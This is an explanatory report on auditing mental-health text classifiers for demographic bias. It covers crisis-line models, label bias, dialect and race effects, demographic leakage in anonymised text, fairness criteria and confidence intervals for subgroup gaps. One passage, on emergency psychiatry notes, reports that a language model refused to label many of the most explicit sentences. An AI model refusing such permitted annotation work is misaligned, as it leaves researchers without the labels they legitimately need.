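# Auditing mental-health text classifiers for demographic bias when the data are anonymous

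## Mental-health text classifiers and what a fairness audit needs

A mental-health text classifier is a model that assigns a person a mental-health label or risk score based on text. The text may be a social media post, a chat with a crisis counsellor, a clinician's notes, an interview transcript or a written answer to a survey question. The output may be a yes or no for depression, an estimate of how severe the person's anxiety is, or the probability that they are close to a suicide attempt. Crisis lines use such models to decide whom to answer first, and some chatbot companies use them to decide when a human should step in.

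These models make mistakes, and they may make more of them for some demographic groups than for others. For example, a classifier that finds most depressed women might miss many depressed men. A fairness audit measures whether a classifier's errors differ between groups such as genders, races or age bands. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and this is difficult because a lot of mental-health text comes from services that promise their users anonymity.

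### From text to action

Most language research on suicide risk has used social media posts or clinical notes, according to *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026). Crisis conversations differ from these because two people are talking and the helpline worker judges the risk during the conversation. A 2026 review, *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, nonetheless finds that the most developed work is in crisis chats and hotline conversations, where people write or speak during acute distress and every message has a timestamp.

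Text must be converted into numbers before a model can use it. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. The oldest is a lexicon, a list of words and phrases tied to a concept such as hopelessness, which a program counts in the text. Anyone can check why a lexicon produced a high count. But a list containing "worthless" will not match "unworthy", and a simple count treats "depressed" and "maybe I'm depressed" alike. Embeddings address the first problem by representing the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A developer can also skip these steps and give the whole text to a large language model with written instructions to rate it.

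To turn word counts or embeddings into a score, developers usually train a predictive model on texts whose outcome they already know. The model then gives each new text a number, such as a 0.7 probability of suicidal thoughts. Some systems return a category instead. *Between Help and Harm*, for example, sorts messages into six types of crisis, including self-harm and anxiety crisis, or into "no crisis".

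To use a classifier's scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which people are flagged. A lower threshold catches more of the people who have the condition but also flags more of the people who don't. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that offers support by text message, reported in *Embracing AI to Save Lives* that a redesigned model cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

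Services respond to a classifier's flag in different ways. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, in late 2017 the organisation's model processed texters' opening messages and moved high-risk people to the top of the queue. Supportiv, a company that runs small anonymous group chats, uses its classifier to alert the chat's human moderator. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by current or former Supportiv employees, reports that the moderator then asks the user directly about wanting to die right now, on average 71 seconds after the alert. If the user says yes or cannot confirm being safe, the screen switches to a list of crisis services.

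The mental-health chatbot Sona works more slowly, screening for suicide risk after each conversation ends. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports that a large language model, Claude Opus 4.7, processes the full transcript. If it finds evidence of suicidal thoughts, an alert goes to a team of clinicians, who try to reach the person by phone.

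### One classifier in detail

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) built a model for krisenchat, a German crisis text service for people up to age 25, using 1,348 chat sessions from late 2021 and early 2022. Three trained raters labelled the sessions with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard instrument that runs from a wish to be dead to an actual attempt, and then met to settle their disagreements. Each session fell into one of three classes: not suicidal, suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead, or general thoughts of ending one's life), or advanced suicidal engagement (thoughts of a particular method, intent, preparation or an attempt).

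The model first uses XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages, to turn each message into 768 numbers. Another network then processes the messages in order, since a conversation can get calmer or more desperate as it goes on. The final layer gives a probability for each of the three classes. The team trained the model on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337.

The model classified 79% of test sessions correctly, compared with 61% for an older type of model. Its AUC was 0.89. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result for this kind of task. The best AUC for suicide risk in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, which used patients' narratives about themselves, was about 0.74.

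Accuracy differed widely between classes, however. The model correctly classified every non-suicidal session but only 65% of the sessions with suicidal ideation and 72% of those with advanced engagement. It rarely classified a suicidal session as non-suicidal (the reported rate is 1%), so most of these errors are confusions between the two levels of risk. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers left out sessions too short to judge and replaced comparison sessions that turned out to contain suicidal thoughts. They then duplicated sessions from the rarer classes in the test set, which grew from 337 to 420 sessions, so a counsellor would not see the 79% average accuracy in ordinary use.

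For a fairness audit, accuracy within each demographic group matters more than overall accuracy. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues warn that their sample was not gender-balanced and that the results may lean towards female ways of expressing suicidality. Girls and young women made up more than 85% of krisenchat's contacts in the same period. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) gave this as one reason for studying only female users when they tested a language model on the service's chats. If 85 of every 100 test sessions came from female users, an accuracy of 84% for them and 50% for everybody else would still average out at 79%.

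### Where outcome labels come from

Training and testing a classifier both require an outcome label, which records whether the person has the condition. Depression has no blood test, so the label always comes from someone's report or judgement.

The label often comes from a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 asks people how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, with answers from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The PHQ-8 omits the ninth question, which is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Researchers can use the total score as a measure of severity or apply a cut-off to get a yes-or-no label. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) predicted severity in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*. They asked 963 people to describe their depression and worry in their own words, turned the answers into embeddings,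 and trained models to predict the same people's scores on rating scales. For 145 new participants, the correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.79.

Crisis services rarely have a questionnaire for each user and tend to rely on professional or volunteer judgement. The krisenchat raters worked from transcripts afterwards, whereas at Sahar, an anonymous Israeli helpline, the label comes from the live conversation. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) counted a chat as imminent risk if the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had decided together to bring in the police or the online child protection bureau. Three psychologists later reviewed 600 chats without seeing the volunteers' labels. Their agreement with the volunteers was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is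 perfect. That is decent, but it still leaves many chats on which trained people differ.

Social media data usually lack clinical assessments and questionnaire results, so researchers often treat users who have publicly written that they have a diagnosis as the cases and other users as the comparison group. This method produces large datasets with little effort, but it restricts the cases to people willing to announce a diagnosis, and the comparison group will include some people who are depressed but haven't said so.

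Two sources can give different answers for the same person. In the first phase of the Sona study, 22 people who had reported some thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9 also completed a suicide screening with a clinician by phone. Fifteen answered no to all four of its main questions. An auditor has to treat one source as the truth, though its errors may differ between groups.

### Three pieces of information for each person

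For each person, an audit needs a linked prediction, outcome label and group label (the person's recorded demographic group).

The auditor can calculate two rates from the prediction and the outcome label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. It is called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier flags. Specificity is 100% minus the FPR.

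Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on dialogues labelled by four clinical experts. It raised an alert for all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts (a TPR of 100%) and for 2 of 309 dialogues with no warning signs (an FPR of about 0.6%). The Sahar model found only 49% of the imminent-risk chats, but its task was much harder. It had to distinguish people in immediate danger from people who were suicidal but not in immediate danger, whereas the Sona figures exclude ambiguous dialogues, so the results don't show that Sona's classifier is twice as good.

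The auditor needs the group label to calculate the same rates separately for, say, men and women, rather than only overall. The outcome label matters just as much, because an auditor with only predictions and genders might find that a classifier flags twice as many women as men but could not tell whether twice as many women needed help.

### What a missed case and a false alarm cost

On 1 December 2017, a viral Instagram post brought Crisis Text Line a record number of texters. One of them wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The model moved the message to the front of the queue, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds. If the model had missed the message, that person would have waited with everybody else. Crisis Text Line reported that its model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. If the missed 14% come mostly from one group, people in that group wait longer when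 waiting is most dangerous.

A single false alarm is usually less serious than a missed case, but there can be many more of them. Shukla and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 3.19% of Supportiv's chats. At that rate, 319 of every 10,000 chats would contain suicidal thoughts, and a classifier with an FPR of 5% would raise about 484 false alarms among the rest. For the user, a false alarm may mean a blunt question from a moderator or an unexpected phone call. Some Sona users whom clinicians contacted said they were surprised but appreciated the call.

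In the extreme case, an alert can lead to a police visit. During the Sona study, a clinician asked a county crisis service to check on a participant, and local police went to see the person, who denied any suicidal intent and did not go to hospital. A questionnaire answer prompted that check, but classifier alerts go to the same team. Low and colleagues note that the harms of emergency interventions may vary across populations. If so, false positives can harm one group more than another even when both groups have the same FPR.

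### Four situations that people call anonymous

Strictly speaking, data are anonymous if nobody can reasonably trace them to a person, either because the service never collected identifying details or because it irreversibly removed them. De-identified data have only had a list of identifiers removed, so tracing a person may still be possible. Both kinds of data can include group labels. For example, a chat transcript marked "female, 18 to 25" can still be anonymous. But group labels are often missing from data that people describe as anonymous, and the reason they are missing matters.

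Sometimes a dataset lacks demographic information because nobody collected it. Low and colleagues downloaded thousands of posts from Reddit's mental-health forums and used only the text of each post. They could use published figures to describe Reddit's users in general as mostly male and fairly young. But those figures can't show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on posts by women, because no individual post is labelled with its author's gender.

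More often the service asks but lets people decline. *Medication-related suicide plans in children and adolescents* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of Crisis Text Line's texters fill in its optional survey after the conversation. For Shout, a similar service in the UK, *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of 13.75% and reports that the answers over-represented some demographic groups. The helplines in *The Use of Helplines and Telehealth Support in Aotearoa/New Zealand* lacked gender for only 10% of contacts, age for 17% and ethnicity for 25%, but even there, younger people were more likely to have no gender or ethnicity on record. An auditor can calculate error rates for the people who answered, but the classifier may treat the others differently.

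A service may also collect group labels and then delete them, along with names and addresses, before it shares the data. Anonymising text does not require deleting the labels. Shout removed names, phone numbers and addresses before researchers saw any conversations, but the researchers could still use the survey answers on age and gender. A Louisiana crisis service supplied anonymised transcripts with the teenagers' self-reported demographics for *Temporal dynamics of teen crisis help-seeking following hurricanes*. A service that deleted the labels from the shared copy may still have them in its original data.

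Finally, the service may hold the group labels but not share them with outside auditors. Sahar's users state their age range and gender when they enter the chat, but the helpline's confidentiality agreements prevent the dataset from being made public, and outsiders have to ask the researchers for access. Crisis Text Line shares its de-identified conversations only with selected academic collaborators. Such a service could run the audit itself, but an outside auditor would first need its permission.

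## How demographic bias enters the data and the model

A classifier learns which features of people's language go with which outcome labels. If it works worse for one group, the cause may lie in the language, the choice of people whose texts it was trained on, the labels, or any pretrained model it was built on. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more texts from men will help a model trained on texts from too few men, but it won't help much if doctors overlooked depression in half of the men whose records supplied the labels.

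### Groups express distress differently

Psychologists have long linked depression with frequent use of "I", "me" and "my", which many of them take as a sign of self-focused attention. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026), an analysis of conversations in primary care, also associates depressive symptoms with more of these pronouns.

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether the marker works equally well for Black and White Americans. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, stated their race and shared their Facebook status updates. The researchers matched the two groups to be equal in size and similar in age and gender. The final sample had 868 people, 76% of them female.

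Across the whole sample, people with more severe depression used "I" more, as expected, but this link held only among White participants. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use did not vary with the severity of their depression. Use of "I" varied about as much among Black participants as among White participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the difference. The team also grouped words into topics, and 23 negative topics were associated with higher PHQ-9 scores overall. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, the association held only among White participants.

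These results suggest that a classifier that treats "I" as a sign of depression would raise the scores of Black users who are not depressed, and that the word would not help it identify those who are.

Rai and colleagues then trained one model on White participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text from Black participants. They tested each model on people from both groups whose posts it had not seen. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

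| Training text | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.204 | 0.126 |

The predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores in the best case and less than 2% for Black participants with either model, based on the squared correlations. Training on Black participants' own posts did not help, and the resulting model did better on White participants than on Black participants. The pattern was the same when the researchers used embeddings from the language model BERT instead of word counts and topics. With these embeddings, the correlation for the model trained and tested on Black participants was 0.058, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

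Differences between languages can cause similar failures when a classifier works from speech. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) describes models that transfer fairly well between Western languages but fail between English and Mandarin. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable helps determine which word it is, so speakers have less freedom to vary their pitch with their mood.

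### Too few examples, or too little signal

A simpler explanation for a performance gap is that the training data included too few people from one group. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the training texts. If 90 of every 100 texts come from women, a pattern that slightly improves predictions for women's texts and worsens them for men's can still lower the total error, so training preserves it.

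Unbalanced data are common. Rai and colleagues note that the datasets behind depression models do not reflect the racial make-up of the US population. Girls and young women account for most of krisenchat's contacts. Readers often can't tell how unbalanced the data were. *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* (Straw and Callison-Burch, 2020) reviewed 52 papers on language processing in mental health. Only eight discussed how identity shapes language, and two of those included a table of demographic features. None of the eight broke down its model's results by group.

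Collecting more data from the missing group may not close the gap, which was still large in the Facebook study even though both groups supplied similar amounts of text. More examples reduce the errors caused by fitting a model to chance patterns, but not those that arise because the text lacks the information needed to detect depression. If depressed and non-depressed Black users write much the same things on Facebook, another million status updates will do little to help a model distinguish them. Closing the gap might then require a different kind of text, or speech.

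The study doesn't establish whether this is the case. Each model learned from only a few hundred people, and detecting weak patterns takes more data than detecting strong ones, so a larger sample might raise the 0.126 somewhat. But the same amount of text produced 0.392 for White participants, which suggests that the signal for Black participants is at least much harder to find.

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations. Depression may not show in Black people's language, or it may show in features they did not measure, such as other word categories, tone of voice or speed of speech. For the "I" result, they cite research suggesting that European Americans tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans have a dual model of the self. They also caution that Facebook posts may not represent how people write or talk elsewhere.

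### Clinical notes about boys and girls

Staff write the text in a medical record, so a classifier that uses it also picks up differences in how they write about their patients. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which children at Cincinnati Children's Hospital would be diagnosed with anxiety, using notes written before any such diagnosis. They trained a separate model for each of five age groups and paired every child who had a diagnosis with a child of the same age and sex who did not. The models were weak, averaging 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%.

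The models missed anxiety more often in girls, whose false negative rate (100% minus the TPR) was on average 9 percentage points higher than boys'. A shortage of girls in the data can't explain the gap, because they made up 49% of the examples on average. The gap was 13 points both among 5-year-olds, where girls made up 36% of the training set, and among 15-year-olds, where they made up 69%.

The boys' notes were about 500 words longer, out of roughly 4,000. Their content is a more likely cause of the bias than their length, because the models processed only about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per child, and the text that reached them was almost equally long for both sexes. Many of the boys' notes came from specialist departments such as neurology and gastroenterology, while the girls' came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. Ive and colleagues suggest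 that these departments have different reporting standards.

The team tried two remedies. The first replaced names with neutral labels such as "person1", and "he" and "she" with "they". On its own, this widened the gap by 0.8 points. The second removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words. This cut the average gap by 2.4 points, or 27%, which is the improvement the paper's summary reports. Combining the two remedies brought no further reduction.

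That improvement also varied by age. Among 5-year-olds, the filter shrank the gap from 13 points to 2, but mostly by making the model worse for boys, whose false negative rate rose from 24% to 34%. The girls' rate fell only from 37% to 36%. Among 10-year-olds, the gap widened from 8 points to 14.

### Biased outcome labels

The hospital models learned from diagnosis codes, so a child with undiagnosed anxiety counted as healthy. Such errors do the most damage when they are more common in one group. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have depression, and doctors have diagnosed 80 of the women but only 40 of the men. A classifier trained on these records learns from 60 depressed men who are labeled healthy. If it flags exactly the people with a diagnosis, an audit based on diagnoses will report a TPR of 100% for both sexes, even though the classifier finds 80% of the depressed women and only 40%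 of the depressed men.

Access to diagnosis is one reason for such differences. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that nurses at a Boston hospital discussed conditions like anxiety much more often in their notes on White patients than in those on Black patients. They cite earlier research that doctors under-diagnose and under-treat anxiety disorders in Black people. A real difference in how common anxiety is would produce the same pattern, so the notes alone can't show how many cases doctors missed.

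When people supply the label themselves, its accuracy depends on their willingness to disclose. Straw and Callison-Burch raise this problem for studies that rely on public statements of a diagnosis. If depressed men are less likely than depressed women to make such statements, the classifier will learn from more wrong labels for men than for women. Questionnaires don't require a diagnosis, but they still depend on frank answers. If the Black participants in the Facebook study were less open on the PHQ-9 than the White participants, both models would have predicted their scores badly whatever their posts contained.

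Clinicians' diagnostic habits can also bias the data. American doctors diagnose schizophrenia two to four times as often in Black patients as in White patients, and some researchers think many of these Black patients have depression or a trauma-related disorder instead. A depression classifier trained on such records would treat their notes as examples of people without depression.

Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, looked for signs of clinician bias in the notes of 29,005 emergency psychiatric patients. A language model marked each sentence about the patient as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers used the share of negative sentences as their measure of bias. Patients with a higher share were more likely to have a schizophrenia diagnosis. Once the analysis included this measure, being Black was no longer significantly associated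 with the diagnosis on its own.

That result is consistent with bias, but it isn't strong proof. People with schizophrenia may have more severe symptoms, which would lead an unbiased doctor to write more negative sentences. Valentine and colleagues consider this explanation less likely because their language model refused to label many of the most explicit sentences, but many severe symptoms can be described in milder words. Adding the measure also raised the explained variation only from 19% to 20%.

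Some labels come from annotators who judge the text, and their backgrounds can affect how they label it. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For the AAVE tweets, they treated only the labels from Black annotators who speak the dialect as correct. Measured this way, the popular emotion model SpanEmo had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on AAVE tweets, compared with 25% on the others.

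The models' output and the other annotators' labels both correlated more strongly with profanity than the AAVE speakers' labels did. A developer who had hired only annotators who don't speak AAVE would therefore probably have found fewer errors, because their labels would have shared some of the model's mistakes. Only three annotators spoke AAVE, so the exact rates are uncertain. The tweets also concern emotion in general, but a crisis service could have the same problem if its raters are unfamiliar with a texter's dialect.

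### Associations in pretrained models

Most developers start with embeddings or a language model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of text, and these carry associations between social groups and illnesses. Straw and Callison-Burch looked for such associations in two widely used sets of word embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe.

They began with analogies. Because word embeddings are lists of numbers, a program can add and subtract them. To complete "British is to depression as Irish is to ...", it computes

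depression − British + Irish

and looks for the word whose numbers are closest to the result. Word2Vec, trained on about 100 billion words of news, returned "alcoholism". For "White is to depression as Black is to ...", it returned "undergone electroshock therapy".

Straw and Callison-Burch also searched for the diagnosis closest to each group's name. For "African American" it was schizoaffective disorder, with a similarity of 0.18 on a scale where 1 means identical. For "woman" it was alcoholism, but the similarity was close to zero, at 0.098. In GloVe, they plotted family words between pairs of opposites and found the female words nearer to "safe" and the male words nearer to "dangerous". A similar result for "innocent" and "violent" did not hold in larger GloVe embeddings. They state that they ran no tests of statistical significance, explaining that they chose an open-ended method to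 discover possible biases.

Another weakness of the analogies, which Lange, Koliousis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, is that a question of the form "British is to depression as Irish is to ..." all but forces the program to return a diagnosis. They compare it to asking which fruit atheists like if Christians like apples. Other researchers have objected that the usual procedure can't return a word from the question, which excludes "depression", the unbiased answer here. Lange and colleagues reply that synonyms can still provide an unbiased answer. When they asked Word2Vec eleven questions about diagnoses and work, only one had a prejudiced first answer: healthy is to employable as depression is to "unemployable". Their subject was different, so this doesn't refute the earlier findings, but it shows how much the answers depend on the question.

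Even a robust association is weak evidence of how a classifier will err. The developer trains the classifier on labelled texts, which can strengthen the association or make it irrelevant. Many people who write about their distress never mention their nationality or race, so a link between "Irish" and "alcoholism" may rarely affect the results. The direction of any effect is also unclear, because a link between "Black" and severe illness might produce more false alarms for Black users but might also lead the classifier to find more of those who are ill. Determining the effect requires comparing the classifier's error rates across groups.

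Newer language models represent the same word differently depending on its context, so researchers look for demographic information in the models' internal activity. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct encodes a patient's gender in a very localised way, while race is more spread out. Researchers can manipulate this information directly and see how the model's answers to clinical questions change.

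### Why deleting the group label does not make a model blind

Withholding people's gender and race from a classifier does not prevent bias, because the text itself contains clues to them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained neural networks on tweets for tasks with no inherent link to demographics, such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The demographic groups were equally common in every class, so knowing a writer's group did not help with the task. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the writer's group from the numbers that the trained network produced for each tweet.

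With the mention task, the attacker was right 71.5% of the time for race, 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure for race is probably too high, because the race labels were estimates based partly on the words in the tweets. With a second task, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, the attacker's accuracy for race rose from 64.5% to 73.5% when the researchers made the racial groups unequally common in the two classes. Mental-health data often have a similar imbalance, since recorded diagnoses are rarely equally common in every group.

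Elazar and Goldberg also tried to remove the information by adversarial training, which penalises the network whenever a built-in classifier, the adversary, correctly predicts the group. In one experiment the adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, about chance level, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same network's output still reached 56%. A developer who checked only the adversary's accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

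Adam and colleagues later found the same problem in clinical notes. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or White. The best AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two physicians who judged ten of the Boston notes were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so a human reviewer would be unlikely to notice the clues the models used. Some clues were illnesses more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others came from what nurses chose to record, such as reddened skin or a visiting husband. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73.

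The presence of this information doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They assigned an imaginary condition to half of the patients at random and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. They then removed explicit mentions of race from the notes and trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the notes. When the invented decisions had a gap of 10 percentage points between the races, the model's recommendations had a gap of 3 points, and when the gap in the decisions was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was almost 10. A diagnosis is also a human decision, so bias in outcome labels could pass into a mental-health classifier in the same way.

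Chat logs contain similar clues. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed every message flagged as stating the user's demographics and asked a language model to infer their gender, age bracket and country from the rest. The model did far better than simple baselines, but it misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male.

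A classifier can still treat boys and girls differently after a crisis service deletes gender from its chat records. The deletion also removes the group labels that an auditor would use to check for this.

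## How performance gaps between groups are measured

An auditor who knows everyone's prediction, outcome label and group label can start by counting. Suppose that 1,000 people answer a survey, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and that 20% of each group are depressed. A classifier processes their written answers and produces these results:

| | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Not depressed, not flagged |
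|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 136 | 24 | 64 | 576 |
| Group B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 144 |

Overall, the classifier finds 160 of the 200 depressed people, a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.80. It finds 85% of the depressed people in group A but only 60% of those in group B. The overall TPR doesn't show this gap because four in five of the depressed people belong to group A.

### Five fairness criteria

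A fairness criterion requires some quantity to be the same in every group. The table gives five common criteria and their values in the example, with P standing for probability.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | P(flagged, given depressed), the TPR | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Equalized odds | The TPR and also P(flagged, given not depressed), the FPR | 0.85 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.10 |
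| Demographic parity | P(flagged) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Predictive parity | P(depressed, given flagged), the positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | P(depressed, given score s), for every score s | 0.68 if flagged, 0.04 if not | 0.60 if flagged, 0.10 if not |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its main example of equal opportunity was lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In screening, people usually get help by being flagged, so equal opportunity is useful for checking whether the classifier misses a larger share of cases in one group. Equalized odds also checks whether one group has a higher rate of false alarms. Here the false positive rates are equal, so the violation of equalized odds comes entirely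 from missed cases in group B.

Some researchers reduce equalized odds to a single number. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of models that detect depression from visual data, divides the lower TPR by the higher one, does the same for the FPRs, and reports the smaller of the two ratios. In the example this gives 0.71, but a reader can't tell from that number which error rate differs or which group is worse off. Ratios can also mislead when rates are low. FPRs of 1% and 2% produce a ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only one percentage point.

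Predictive parity matters to whoever receives the alerts. In group B, 40% of flags are false alarms, compared with 32% in group A, even though the FPRs are the same, because group B has fewer correct flags. Calibration shows whether scores overstate or understate the risk in one group. A yes-or-no classifier has only two scores, and in the example a "no" is less reliable for group B, where 10% of unflagged people are depressed, than for group A, where 4% are.

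Demographic parity is the only one of the five that ignores the outcome label. Hardt and colleagues point out two flaws in it. First, a useless classifier can satisfy it. If the service stopped using the classifier for group B and flagged 50 of the group's 200 members at random, both groups would have a flag rate of 25%, but the service would flag only about 10 of the 40 depressed people in group B.

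Second, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that has the condition). Suppose that 40% of group B were depressed instead of 20%. A perfect classifier would flag 160 of the 800 people in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B. Flagging the same total of 240 people at equal rates would mean flagging 192 in group A and 48 in group B, which would produce 32 false alarms in group A and 32 missed cases in group B.

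### How uncertain a gap is

The TPR for group B is based on 40 people, and a different 40 would have given a somewhat different figure. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, arguing that an auditor can estimate the rates very accurately when the groups are reasonably balanced. Many mental-health datasets are too small or too unbalanced for such accurate estimates.

The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error. For the gap between two TPRs it is

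√(0.85 × 0.15 / 160 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 40) ≈ 0.082

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the estimated gap is 0.25, plus or minus 0.16. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gap could be as small as 0.09 or as large as 0.41. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Even an unlimited number of extra respondents from group A would reduce the margin only from 0.16 to 0.15.

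The interval widens quickly when the auditor divides group B further, for example by gender and then by age. The next table assumes that the classifier still finds 60% of the cases in each subgroup, and compares each subgroup with the 160 cases in group A.

| Depressed people in the subgroup | Found | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (all of group B) | 24 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| 20 (half) | 12 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
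| 10 (a quarter) | 6 | 0.25 | −0.06 to 0.56 |

With ten cases, the same gap is no longer statistically significant. Merging small groups narrows the confidence interval, and *Context Matters* did this by comparing White participants with everyone else. But a merged TPR of 0.60 could be the average of 0.80 in one group and 0.40 in another.

A non-significant result is weak evidence of fairness. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a model that identifies depression from health records and found no significant difference between White and non-White patients. Only 872 patients had a reliable outcome label. About 235 of them (27%) were non-White, and only those with depression count towards that group's true positive rate. The method also uses data from 28,766 unlabeled patients to make the estimates more precise, but the audit could still have missed a real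 gap.

The formula fails for very small groups. If a classifier finds all five cases in a subgroup, the formula gives its TPR of 100% a margin of error of zero. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup evaluation, uses the Wilson interval for such rates instead. In this example, the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method like the one above only when all four counts in the comparison are at least 30. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and simulates the gap many times. Under this rule, even the undivided group B is too small for the ordinary formula, since the classifier found 24 of its cases and missed 16. The switch makes little difference here, because the Bayesian interval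 is about 0.10 to 0.41.

Some groups are too small for a shortage of flags to be statistically significant, even if the classifier flags none of their members. If a classifier leaves 90% of people unflagged, a group needs at least 35 members, because 35 people would all go unflagged by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

Many auditors skip these calculations and apply a fixed limit, such as a gap of 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues tried this on criminal-justice data, randomly splitting the data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits, so the audit result depended on how the data happened to be split.

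A limit is still useful if the auditor accounts for the uncertainty. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. It distinguishes formal certification of a violation, where a false accusation is the more serious error, from early screening, where missing a problem is worse. In the example, the one-sided version of the ordinary formula gives 95% confidence that the gap is at least 0.11. That is enough to certify a violation of a 0.10 tolerance, but not of a 0.15 tolerance.

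### Many groups, many chances to be wrong

Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. If the classifier were equally accurate for all of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce two false findings on average. The chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent.

The gap in the example has a p-value of about 0.0024, meaning that if the TPRs were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 24 times in 10,000. This is strong evidence of a difference if the auditor planned to compare only groups A and B, but weaker evidence if the gap was the most striking of 40 results. A standard correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the threshold is 0.00125, so the gap is not statistically significant after correction.

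The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues combine with their certification test, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/40, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its limit counts as a finding. If another subgroup had a smaller p-value than the gap in the example, both would count, since the second limit is 0.0025. The procedure aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings.

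In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès repeatedly draw random samples from the audit data, with replacement, to see how much the gaps vary. They use this variation to calculate bounds that hold for all the subgroups at once.

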